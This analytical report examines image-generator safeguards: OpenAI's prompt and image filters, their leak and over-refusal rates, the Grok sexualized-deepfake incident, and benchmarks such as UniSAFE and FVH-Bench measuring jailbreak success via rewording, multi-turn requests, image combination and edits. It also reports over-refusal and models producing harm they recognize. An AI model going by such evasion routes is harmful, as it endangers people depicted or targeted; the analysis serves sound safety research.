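The chat model made almost no difference to unsafe results or over-refusal on the realistic prompts. It may respond to signs of bad intent, which are common in an attacker's conversation but rare in an ordinary request. That would explain why it seldom refused the harmless requests but also let through nearly all of the remaining violations.

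Realistic prompts led to more unsafe pictures than deliberate attacks did. OpenAI describes the realistic set as representative of real use, but also says that it drew the examples from across its safety categories. The set therefore probably has a much higher proportion of risky requests than ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show that 7% of all ChatGPT pictures broke the rules. The filters may also have been more lenient on these prompts, since they refused hardly any of the legitimate ones.

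The chat model's contribution also depended on the subject. These are the results on the human testers' conversations:

| Subject | Conversations | Unsafe results | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | 364 | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 1,266 | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 25 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 4.1% → 4.1% |

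We can't conclude much from the last row because it covers only 25 conversations. Its 0.1% figure is also puzzling, since a single failure would be 4%.

The refusals reduced unsafe results and increased over-refusal most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery. Unsafe results in this category fell by nearly half, but the system now refused one in five allowed requests. The effect was smaller on the artificial conversations, where unsafe results fell from 4.1% to 3.2% and over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 17.9%.

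This is probably because the rules on these subjects depend so much on context. OpenAI gives the example of telling bullying from self-deprecating humor. A cruel caricature can look the same whether it shows the user or the user's classmate, and the conversation may be the only way to tell who it shows. A chat model can use the conversation, but it can also misread it. Nudity, by contrast, is usually visible in the finished picture, so a filter that checks the picture needs the conversation less.

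### How much do the two filters overlap?

OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 filters on pictures instead of conversations, using 3,112 adversarial prompts. An automatic grader judged each resulting picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then checked whether the prompt layer or the image layer would have caught each picture that broke the rules.

OpenAI ran this test in instant mode, which generates images without reasoning first, and in thinking mode, which it trained in safe completion. Both layers judged the same pictures, so we can work out from OpenAI's totals how much the layers overlap.

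| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The image layer was better in both modes, as we'd expect of a check that examines the picture itself. But the prompt layer also caught many of the forbidden pictures that the image layer missed. In instant mode, it caught 60 of those 87 pictures, or 69%, not far below the 77% it caught of all forbidden pictures. In thinking mode, it caught 46% of the pictures that the image layer missed, compared with 48% of all forbidden pictures.

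The prompt layer did almost as well on the pictures that the image layer missed as on the rest. So the two layers seem to make largely separate mistakes, which is a good reason to keep a prompt filter even when the image filter has higher recall.

These figures show the benefit of the second layer, but the card doesn't include how many harmless pictures the layers would have blocked.

### Why did safe completion barely reduce the leak?

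The share of all pictures that broke the rules and got past both layers is the leak rate. It equals the share of pictures that broke the rules multiplied by the share of those that the filters missed. For the two modes, it comes to

instant mode: 27 / 3,112 = 0.87%

thinking mode: 58 / 6,944 = 0.84%

These are practically the same. With only 27 leaked pictures in instant mode, another run of the test could easily have produced 20 or 35.

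Thinking mode drew about 70% fewer forbidden pictures per attempt, so we might have expected a much bigger improvement. If the filters had caught the same proportion as in instant mode, the leak rate would have been

6.7% × 3.9% = 0.26%

But they missed 12.5% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. The higher miss rate in thinking mode almost cancelled out the benefit of the training.

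Recall can fall even if the filters haven't become worse, because training may mostly remove the violations that are easy to recognize and leave the hard ones for the filters. In an example with invented numbers, instant mode draws 100 forbidden pictures, 80 blatant and 20 borderline. The filters catch all of the blatant ones and 16 of the borderline ones, for a recall of 96%. Thinking mode recognizes 70 of the blatant requests and draws something harmless instead, but treats the borderline ones as acceptable. That leaves 10 blatant pictures and 20 borderline ones. The same filters catch all 10 blatant ones and 16 of the borderline ones, so their recall drops to 87%, even though four pictures leak in both modes.

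The invented numbers are close to the real ones, but OpenAI doesn't break down the images by difficulty, so we can't confirm that this is what happened. It is plausible, though, because OpenAI trained both the image generator and the monitor on its own content policies, so the two may well make mistakes on the same requests.

Rewording could also be part of the explanation. The prompt layer's recall fell from 77% to 48%, while the image layer's fell only from 87% to 77%. If thinking mode rewords a request before drawing it, and the prompt layer reads the new wording, that layer may be checking text that no longer sounds alarming. The problem would then be easier to detect in the image than in the text, as it was with DALL·E 3's "visual synonyms".

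A third possibility is that some of the leaked pictures weren't violations. If the grader wrongly marked 0.8% of harmless pictures as violations and the filters correctly let them through, that would account for about 52 of the 58 apparent leaks in thinking mode, which had about 6,500 harmless pictures, and 19 of the 27 in instant mode, which had about 2,400. The true leak rates could then be much lower than 0.8% and quite different from each other. Asking the grader ten times doesn't rule this out, because it removes random errors but not a consistent misreading of the rules.

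The repeated runs add to the uncertainty. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. This makes the recall estimate steadier, but pictures drawn from the same prompt are not independent. A prompt that gets past the model and both filters every time would add one leak in instant mode and two or three in thinking mode, so the 58 leaks may come from far fewer prompts.

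Repeating prompts can bias the leak rate if OpenAI ran some more often than others, which it probably did, since 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112. Thinking mode would look worse than it is if the extra pictures came disproportionately from difficult prompts, and better if they came from easy ones. Averaging the results for each prompt before comparing the modes would avoid this problem.

Even if safe completion doesn't reduce leaks, it gives users a picture instead of an error message when thinking mode redirects their request. It also makes the system less dependent on its filters. If both layers failed completely, thinking mode would show the user a forbidden picture on 6.7% of these attempts, and instant mode on 22.0%.

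### Which subjects rely on blocking?

The card for Images 2.5 breaks down the results of another adversarial test by subject. OpenAI records whether the system produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the request, or an unsafe picture got through. These results are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in that release.

| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
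|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

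Sexual and political content have similarly low leak rates, but for different reasons. The system blocked almost nine in ten sexual prompts, while it produced a safe image for nine in ten political prompts.

The test can't establish that training made the political pictures safe. The card doesn't mention safe completion. The rules also allow a great deal of political imagery, so a prompt meant to produce a forbidden picture of a politician may often produce a permitted one without any special training. A prompt for explicit sex is much less likely to do so. And if the system blocks a prompt before generating a picture, the test can't show whether the picture would have been safe.

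A subject's leak rate seems to depend more on how well the filters recognize violations than on how often the safeguards have to intervene. If every blocked request would have led to an unsafe picture, the filters caught over 99% of the unsafe sexual pictures (89.1 out of 89.6) but only 78% of those about wrongdoing (10.2 out of 13.1). That is why wrongdoing has the highest leak rate in the table, even though the system had relatively little to block. Nudity is easy to see, but a diagram for committing a crime can look like any other diagram unless the filter interprets its content and purpose.

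OpenAI ran the same prompts on Images 2.0 for comparison:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare, the other new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

For both new models, the rise in safe pictures and the fall in blocked requests were statistically significant, but the fall in unsafe pictures was not, either overall or for any subject. For sexual content, the rate of unsafe pictures fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which is consistent with four unsafe pictures from the old model and one from the new in a set of only 193 prompts.

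The clearest improvement is that the new models block less without letting more unsafe pictures through. On hate, Sunburst produced safe pictures for 87.7% of prompts, up from 82.7%, while its leak rate stayed at 0.36%. On violence, Flare's share of safe pictures rose from 81.6% to 85.9%, and its leak rate didn't change either. OpenAI didn't adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons, so one or two of the differences between subjects may be due to chance.

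Images 2.0's leak rate was 1.64% in this test and 0.87% in the April test. Such rates depend on the prompts, so only results from the same test are comparable.

### Do older and newer generators share filters?

If filters sit outside the generator, a company could use the same ones for a diffusion model and a native model. Outsiders can't inspect the filters, but they can test whether the company's models refuse similar requests.

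In March 2026, researchers at Sony AI tested 14 image generators with 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, superheroes, cartoon characters, video game characters and company logos (Hoag, Modas et al., 2026, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*). Some prompts named the subject, while others only described it, such as one for a fruit with a bite taken out of its left side. A vision-language model then judged whether each picture contained a recognizable character, person or logo.

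The three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, never refused. The 11 commercial models differed enormously.

| Provider | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5: 1%; Stable Image Core: 1%; Stable Image Ultra: 1% |
| Google | Imagen 4: 5%; Imagen 3: 6%; Nano Banana: 11% |
| OpenAI | DALL·E 3: 11%; GPT Image 1: 16% |
| Runway | Gen-4 Image: 31% |
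| Amazon | Nova Canvas: 37%; Titan Image G2: 50% |

Google's Imagen models and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 are diffusion models, while Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, the developer version of GPT-4o's image generator, are native. When Hoag and colleagues ranked the models by refusal rate, those from the same company were always next to each other. The researchers suggest that a company's models may share filters or that company policy may keep them similarly strict.

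This grouping by company is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a random ranking of these 11 models would put every company's models next to each other only about once in 2,300 times. But it depends on the order of Nano Banana and DALL·E 3, which both had refusal rates of 11% after rounding. If they had swapped places, neither Google's models nor OpenAI's would have been together. Nano Banana also refused about twice as often as either Imagen model, so any filters the three share probably have different settings or other safeguards around them.

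The hosting service doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The researchers used Amazon's Bedrock service to access both Stability AI's and Amazon's models, but Stability AI's refused about 1% of prompts, while Amazon's refused about 43% on average.

The refusal rates by category are stronger evidence of shared filters at Google than at OpenAI. For both Imagen 3 and Imagen 4, superheroes and villains were the only category with a refusal rate above 5%. DALL·E 3 was the only commercial model that refused logos more than any other category, at 24%. GPT Image 1 therefore had a different pattern from DALL·E 3, though their overall refusal rates were fairly similar. OpenAI may have changed its filters between the two models, or the native model may have added refusals of its own.

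In the test, the Amazon and Runway models refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly all of those in the other four categories. When the prompt only described the subject, their refusal rates were two to five times lower. A list of forbidden names would explain most of that difference. But Titan Image G2 still refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones, so it must have some other check, perhaps one that recognizes the character in the finished picture.

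Even these three strict models refused only 1–2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30–70% of prompts in the other categories. All 14 generators produced recognizable protected material for more than 10% of prompts, and six did so for more than 40%.

On average, the models seldom refused prompts describing celebrities, yet they produced recognizable celebrities less often than any other kind of subject. Hoag and colleagues mention that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered the faces afterwards, either of which would protect people without causing a refusal. But many of the descriptions were also too generic to identify anyone. Daniel Craig's describes a tall, lean actor with short dark hair and piercing blue eyes, which fits plenty of other actors.

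Other features of the test could have affected the results. The named prompts also specified the category and origin, such as "comic superhero/villain - DC Comics", which may have made refusals more likely. Some descriptions were wrong, including one that gave Wonder Woman golden hair. The judge was right about only 68% of the pictures in a separate human-labeled set, so the rates of recognizable material are rough estimates.

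The refusal rates are more reliable, because the researchers took them from the error codes that each provider returned. Those codes show only that content moderation stopped the request, not whether the cause was a list of blocked names, a prompt classifier or a check on the finished picture.

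## What must be checked when the model can edit photographs and draw instructions?

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it identified three abilities as new risks. The model could transform pictures that users uploaded, produce images that could pass for photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including requests for legible text and diagrams.

A filter that reads only the prompt misses much of the harm. If a user uploads a photograph and types "put her on a beach", the prompt doesn't show whether "her" means a child, an adult or a cartoon character. A short request for a diagram can also produce instructions that aren't in the prompt.

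### Checking uploaded photographs

OpenAI looks for child sexual abuse material in uploads in two ways. It first compares each upload with known material, using Safer, a tool from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn. Tools of this kind compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from each picture. After a confirmed match, OpenAI rejects the upload, reports it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and bans the user's account.

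Matching only finds pictures that are already on a list, so OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier on both uploads and generated pictures to look for new abuse material. Matching covers only uploads, which makes sense because a newly generated picture will rarely be on any list. Another classifier blocks generated sexual content that involves minors.

An ordinary family photograph would pass both upload checks, even if the user wanted to turn it into abusive material. At launch, OpenAI therefore banned all edits of photorealistic children, including harmless ones. Users could still generate a photorealistic child from a text prompt, subject to the other rules. Editing a photograph is riskier because the child in it is probably real.

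Under the ban, the system only has to recognize whether an upload shows a child, rather than judge what each edit would do to the child.

### Which mistakes does the person classifier make?

OpenAI adapted a classifier from Sora, its video generator, to label each upload as "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult", or "photorealistic child". A picture that shows both an adult and a child should be labeled "photorealistic child". OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures, about half of them photorealistic.

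| What the picture shows | Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

OpenAI doesn't break down the errors further, but we can estimate them from these figures. The classifier missed 3% of the children, so it labeled at most about 33 of them as adults. It also mislabeled about 206 of the 919 adults. Some of those may have been labeled "no photorealistic person", but only about 20 photorealistic people in total received that label. The classifier must therefore have labeled at least 186 or so adults as children, about 20% of the 919.

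So the classifier was at least five times as likely to mistake an adult for a child as to mistake a child for an adult. This was intended, because the classifier was tuned to favor recall for children.

More of the classifier's "child" labels could be wrong in ordinary use than the 80% precision suggests, because the test set contained more children than adults. Suppose 1,000 uploads show 900 adults and 100 children. At the same error rates, the classifier would flag 97 of the children and about 180 of the adults, so nearly two thirds of its "child" labels would be wrong. Those adults would be unable to edit their own portraits. The real error rate may be lower if OpenAI's test included unusually many young-looking adults.

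The classifier also had difficulty judging photorealism. By the same kind of estimate, it wrongly found a photorealistic person in about one in nine of the other pictures. Photorealism matters beyond child safety. For example, OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic and fictional pictures but tries to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in some contexts, so its filters have to judge how a scene looks as well as what it contains. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 both warn that greater realism could make deepfakes (fake pictures of real people or events) more convincing.

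### Grok and the sexualized edits

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, released photo editing with much weaker protection. The consequences appear in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law.

Around April 2025, xAI began letting people edit pictures by writing to the @Grok account on X, the social network run by its sister company. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved a person's face during edits. On December 23 and 24, X pictures gained an "Edit Image" button, including pictures of other users.

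Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children. The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words. Pictures that @Grok made in a public thread were public by default, so other people could see any that the safeguards missed.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized deepfakes between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 images of children. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analyzed over 20,000 images Grok generated around the new year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Commissioner took no position on the exact volume.

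xAI did have safeguards. It filtered inputs and outputs, partly with classifiers that checked for key words such as "child", and it used lists of known abuse material. But these checks are a poor fit for photo editing. The user doesn't need to type "child" if the photograph already shows one. A list of known material won't contain an innocent holiday photograph, or the new picture that Grok makes from it.

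In the findings, the Commissioner doesn't mention any earlier ban on editing photographs of children, like the one OpenAI had. xAI later said it had improved at detecting minors in pictures and at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, which suggests both checks had been weak or missing.

Neither company had a way to check whether the person in a photograph had consented. They argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The Commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The Commissioner concluded that although verifying consent might be impractical on a service like X, this made it more important to prevent sexualized deepfakes altogether.

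The companies had also failed to assess the risk properly. X's privacy assessment covered the older Aurora model and didn't include Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI didn't assess @Grok separately because it considered @Grok just another way to reach existing features, ignoring that @Grok published its results. xAI had also rated periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk.

X's reports to European regulators had a similar gap. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual risk reports X produced under EU law assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at only two or three people for most of 2025.

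### What did xAI change?

X started its crisis protocol on December 28, but the main technical changes came more than ten days later. On January 8, xAI blocked requests to @Grok for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying users. It extended the block to its other versions of Grok on January 14. According to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, X announced that day that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing or, in some jurisdictions, create them.

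The changes seem to have had some effect. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell to nearly 10% by mid-January. X told the Canadian investigators in March that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found this unconvincing because X didn't give the original total and users could still make sexualized deepfakes.

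xAI later added stricter limits for people who don't pay, and began testing a system that considers the context of a prompt. The Commissioner had recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They declined, though they agreed to the other recommendations, and in June 2026 the Commissioner still considered the complaint unresolved because they hadn't demonstrated that the safeguards worked.

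The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), an October article citing Reuters, reports that Grok still generated sexualized images when users explicitly said that the people shown had not consented. The article doesn't date this finding, so it may predate some of xAI's fixes. But if a system produces the image even after the user says there is no consent, filters that lack information are not the whole problem.

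In mid-October, the British regulator Ofcom still listed its investigation into X as open on its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the investigation to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and had not yet reached any findings on them. The European Commission is also investigating X, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, as Vergnolle notes.

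It isn't clear whether Grok's image generator was a native model. Its earlier generator, Aurora, which xAI described as autoregressive, fitted the definition fairly well. But Grok Imagine had replaced Aurora five months before the scandal, and xAI hasn't disclosed Grok Imagine's design. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes Grok as a combination of specialized models or components, which could fit either architecture. The scandal is therefore weak evidence about native models in particular. A diffusion model that edits photographs would need the same checks on uploads and finished pictures.

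### How can a picture get instructions past a text filter?

A text filter can check a chatbot's written answer before the user sees it, but it can't read words drawn inside an infographic. Checking the prompt may reveal little, since the user can name a topic and leave the model to fill in the details. A picture filter trained to find nudity or blood won't detect harmful instructions either.

OpenAI treated drawn instructions for illicit activities as a new risk because GPT-4o's image generator was better than earlier models at text and diagrams, and could use the language model's knowledge. On 309 artificial conversations about illicit activities, 2.8% of the results were unsafe with the filters alone, compared with 2.3% when the chat model could also refuse, a difference of only one or two conversations. Over-refusal rose from 2.6% to 5.2%.

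For Images 2.0, OpenAI tested whether infographics made by the model could help someone make dangerous biological substances. It wrote prompts meant to produce useful ones and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. In limited cases, the expert judged an infographic accurate enough to help a novice with a harmful task.

In response, OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological capability, a level in its framework for severe risks. It adapted its biological safety policy to images, and its reasoning monitor checks all of the generator's inputs and outputs against that policy. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse across conversations, and OpenAI can suspend the accounts involved.

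OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 pictures from this risk category and reports that its recall and precision were comparable to those of its text safeguards. It doesn't publish the rates or say how many of the pictures were harmless, and a test without harmless pictures can't reveal false alarms.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI relied instead on the biology and cybersecurity exams in which the image model draws its answers. Neither of the two new models reached the "High" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

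In April, OpenAI set cybersecurity risk aside, reasoning that image models can't write and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. By September, it had added cybersecurity to its checks and was testing what the models could write inside a picture.

In the April test, an expert judged infographics, while the September test graded answers to exam questions, so the lower result for Images 2.5 doesn't mean that its pictures are less useful to a novice than those of Images 2.0. A model might do badly on exam questions because it has to fit all its reasoning into one picture, yet still draw a clear diagram of information that the user or a language model supplies.

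### Pictures whose harm lies in their use

Biological instructions are one case of what *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls "functional visual harm", the risk from what a picture enables rather than what it depicts. For example, a forged record contains nothing shocking, but someone can use it to commit fraud.

The researchers distinguish five harmful functions: guiding dangerous actions, fabricating evidence, imitating digital interfaces, borrowing the authority of an institution or profession, and presenting harmful messages persuasively. Language-model agents drafted 750 requests across these functions and ten subject areas. The researchers kept 669, each approved by at least four of five human reviewers.

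They gave the requests to 11 image generators. Three AI models then scored how fully each picture achieved the harmful purpose, from 1 to 5. These are the results for six of the generators:

| Generator | Requests refused | Pictures scoring above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 62.5% |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 85.6% |
| ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | 38.4% |
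| xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image | 0.5% | 16.6% |

The 11 models refused an average of 2.45% of requests. GPT Image 2 refused most often, but the pictures it did produce were the most likely to achieve the harmful purpose. Wan 2.7 Image refused almost nothing and did the least harm by this measure, mainly because it was worse at drawing what the prompt asked for.

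Across the generators, the correlation between following the prompt accurately and achieving the harmful purpose was 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an accurate response to a harmful request is usually harmful. But it means that a developer who improves text and layout without improving the safeguards is likely to make the problem worse.

These refusal rates are far below the 23% of adversarial prompts that OpenAI's safeguards for Images 2.0 blocked in the company's own September test, but the two tests used different prompts and standards. Zhu and colleagues judged whether a picture served a harmful purpose, while OpenAI checked for violations of its own rules, which may allow some of the pictures that the benchmark counts as harmful.

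In a separate test, five people compared 100 pictures with text versions of the same content. They rated the pictures as more useful for all five harmful functions, especially for fabricated evidence and imitation interfaces. A picture of a receipt, for example, is more convincing than a sentence claiming that a payment took place.

The researchers also tested whether safety classifiers could recognize these pictures, using 500 harmful pictures from the benchmark and 200 harmless ones in the same formats, such as diagrams and records.

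| Detector | Recall | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture only | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, picture and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate checks for each function | 90.8% | 0% |

The first six rows show dedicated safety classifiers, all of which missed more than half of the harmful pictures. Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many when it also had the prompt, because a picture's purpose is often clear only from the wording of the request.

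GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did better even when asked only whether the picture broke a safety policy. Splitting that question up gave the best results. For each of the five functions, the detector checked whether the picture contained relevant content, whether that content was substantively harmful, and whether the visual presentation supported the harm. It then checked for context that made the picture harmless, such as a warning. This took an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one.

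The 90.8% is probably optimistic for a real product. The detector's five checks match the five categories the researchers used to write the harmful requests, an advantage it wouldn't have against a new kind of misuse. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which would block many legitimate diagrams and documents on a service with millions of users.

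## How well do native models resist attempts to get around their safeguards?

Zhu and colleagues gave 11 generators undisguised harmful requests, and the generators refused very few of them. A user who is refused can reword the request, spread it over several messages, or put part of it into an uploaded picture. Such attempts to get a forbidden result past the safeguards are called jailbreaks. Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of test requests that end in a harmful output.

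In the broadest published test, the commercial native systems of 2025 produced harmful pictures for a quarter to half of the requests. Most open-weight models did worse on direct requests. Other tests suggest that the commercial safeguards respond much more to the wording of a request than to the accompanying pictures.

### One harmful picture, four ways to ask for it

Lee and colleagues published the broadest test, UniSAFE, in March 2026. It has 6,802 requests across seven combinations of input and output, based on descriptions of 781 harmful images and 1,226 harmful texts. Each image has four requests, which ask the model to create it from a written description, edit an existing image, combine two images, or build it up over four turns. Each text has three requests, which ask for it in writing, in writing placed inside an image, or through a question about an image.

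The harmful picture is the same in all four requests, so any difference in the results must come from how the request is made. The editing and combining tasks use parts that look harmless by themselves, such as a photograph of a politician and a photograph of a prison cell. A picture that combines them could pass for news of an arrest.

Google's Gemini 2.5 models drafted most of the requests and drew the input pictures. Two experts had to approve each item, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers dropped any case whose input picture Gemini refused to draw. This may have counted slightly against Google, since its own model had not refused any of the remaining pictures.

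They tested 15 models. Four of them show the range of attack success rates:

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a description | 26.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 44.9% | 55.0% |
| Combination of two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | 26.1% | not supported |
| Picture built over four turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 17.4% | 60.2% |
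| Text from a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Text from a request inside an image | 5.5% | 26.5% | 32.8% | 46.1% |
| Text from a picture and a question | 12.7% | 36.0% | 34.6% | 42.0% |

GPT-5 was most vulnerable when combining two pictures, and Gemini 2.5 when building a picture over several turns. Gemini was no more vulnerable when combining pictures than when given a plain description, so the added risk of combining harmless pictures depends on the system.

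OmniGen2 and BAGEL are open-weight models. Of the 12 open-weight models that could draw from a description, 11 had an attack success rate above 55%. On the harder tasks, open models looked safer than commercial ones. For combining pictures, their average attack success rate was 27.6%, against 39.2% for commercial models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand these instructions and drew something arbitrary, which was usually harmless. A low attack success rate can therefore result from good safeguards or from a poor ability to carry out the instructions.

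The researchers also broke down the results by subject for the three models that could do all seven tasks (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and OmniGen2). These models were fairly robust on sexual and disturbing content, but did worst on one kind of violent picture and on illicit or dangerous activities. Similarly, OpenAI's own filters catch nudity far more reliably than pictures about wrongdoing.

GPT-5's rates are still far above the roughly 1% that OpenAI reported for its 2026 image systems in its own adversarial tests. But OpenAI tested newer systems with different prompts and counted only violations of its own rules. UniSAFE uses a separate list of harms, which may cover pictures that OpenAI allows.

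### How reliable are the judges?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B each classified every output as harmful or not and rated its severity. A refusal scored 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a severely harmful one 3.

All three judge models rated GPT-5 safer than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but the harm rates they reported varied widely, so the ranking is much more reliable than the rates. When Gemini 2.5 answered written requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 22.6% of the results harmful, Qwen 34.3% and GPT-5 nano 52.3%.

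To check the judges, three people rated up to 3,540 outputs on the same severity scale. Across 20 combinations of model and task, their average ratings correlated at 0.962 with the three judges' averages. This correlation is very high, but it doesn't measure how often a judge was right about a single picture.

The human ratings also weaken one of the study's main findings, that these models are less safe when they produce pictures than when they produce text. We can average the published ratings over the picture tasks and the text tasks:

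| System | People: pictures | People: text | Model judges: pictures | Model judges: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.27 |

The gap is clear for GPT-5, but people saw little difference for Gemini 2.5. Even the GPT-5 result is not a like-for-like comparison, because the picture and text tasks have different harmful targets. For example, only the text targets include malware and financial scams.

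### Which layer refused?

Lee and colleagues counted refusals from the model separately from refusals by the surrounding system. For text, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, while most of Gemini's came from the system. For images, all of both models' refusals came from the system. If that held in general, policy training would have added no refusals to image generation.

That conclusion is uncertain because of the interface the researchers used. According to the study's appendix, they reached GPT-5 through a single developer endpoint for text and images. For Gemini, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. They did not test the ChatGPT app, where the chat model can decline a request before it calls the image tool. The appendix doesn't specify whether a chat model handled the developer requests in the same way.

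How the researchers counted refusals also matters. They looked for stock phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters of a reply, and checked by hand that the phrases covered the refusals. A model that follows safe completion may instead draw a harmless version of the picture, which would count as a safe output but not as a refusal. In this test, however, most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals, so harmless substitutes probably played a small part.

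A newer Google model, Nano Banana 2, does seem to decline in words. *IMPLICIT-Bench* reports that in the interactive interface, the model returned text instead of a picture for some prompts about race and religion. Through the developer interface, it returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. Such caution can also block neutral prompts, as when the model failed in all three attempts at one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people.

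Researchers can test an open-weight model without the system that usually surrounds it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, gave 5,940 editing requests to an image editor from Alibaba, once on their own computers and once through Alibaba's developer service, which runs a version based on the same model. The local copy accepted every request, while the service blocked 6.8% of all requests and 61.9% of those to edit sexually explicit pictures. The service returned error codes for the blocked requests, so it is unclear what caused the blocks.

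*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* also found that open native models did not refuse harmful image requests. In these models, the part that generates images is largely separate from the part that writes text replies, which leaves little opportunity to refuse.

BAGEL and Tar-7B are less safe on written requests than Qwen2.5-7B, the language model they came from, and are also much less likely to start a reply with a refusal. Across 630 harmful written requests, the probability that the first token was a word that typically opens a refusal was 94.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17.3% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL.

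### Can a model recognize harm in its own output?

A model might produce something harmful because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because recognizing it doesn't stop the model. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and compared the answer with an outside judge's. Their self-awareness score is the share of outputs on which the two agree:

SAS = (1/N) · Σⱼ 1[R(yⱼ) = S(yⱼ)]

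N is the number of outputs. R is the outside judge's verdict on output yⱼ, S is the model's own verdict, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise.

Most models scored around 60% but still produced a lot of harmful material. GPT-5 produced the least but scored low. Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes detect a harmful request and still fail to block the result.

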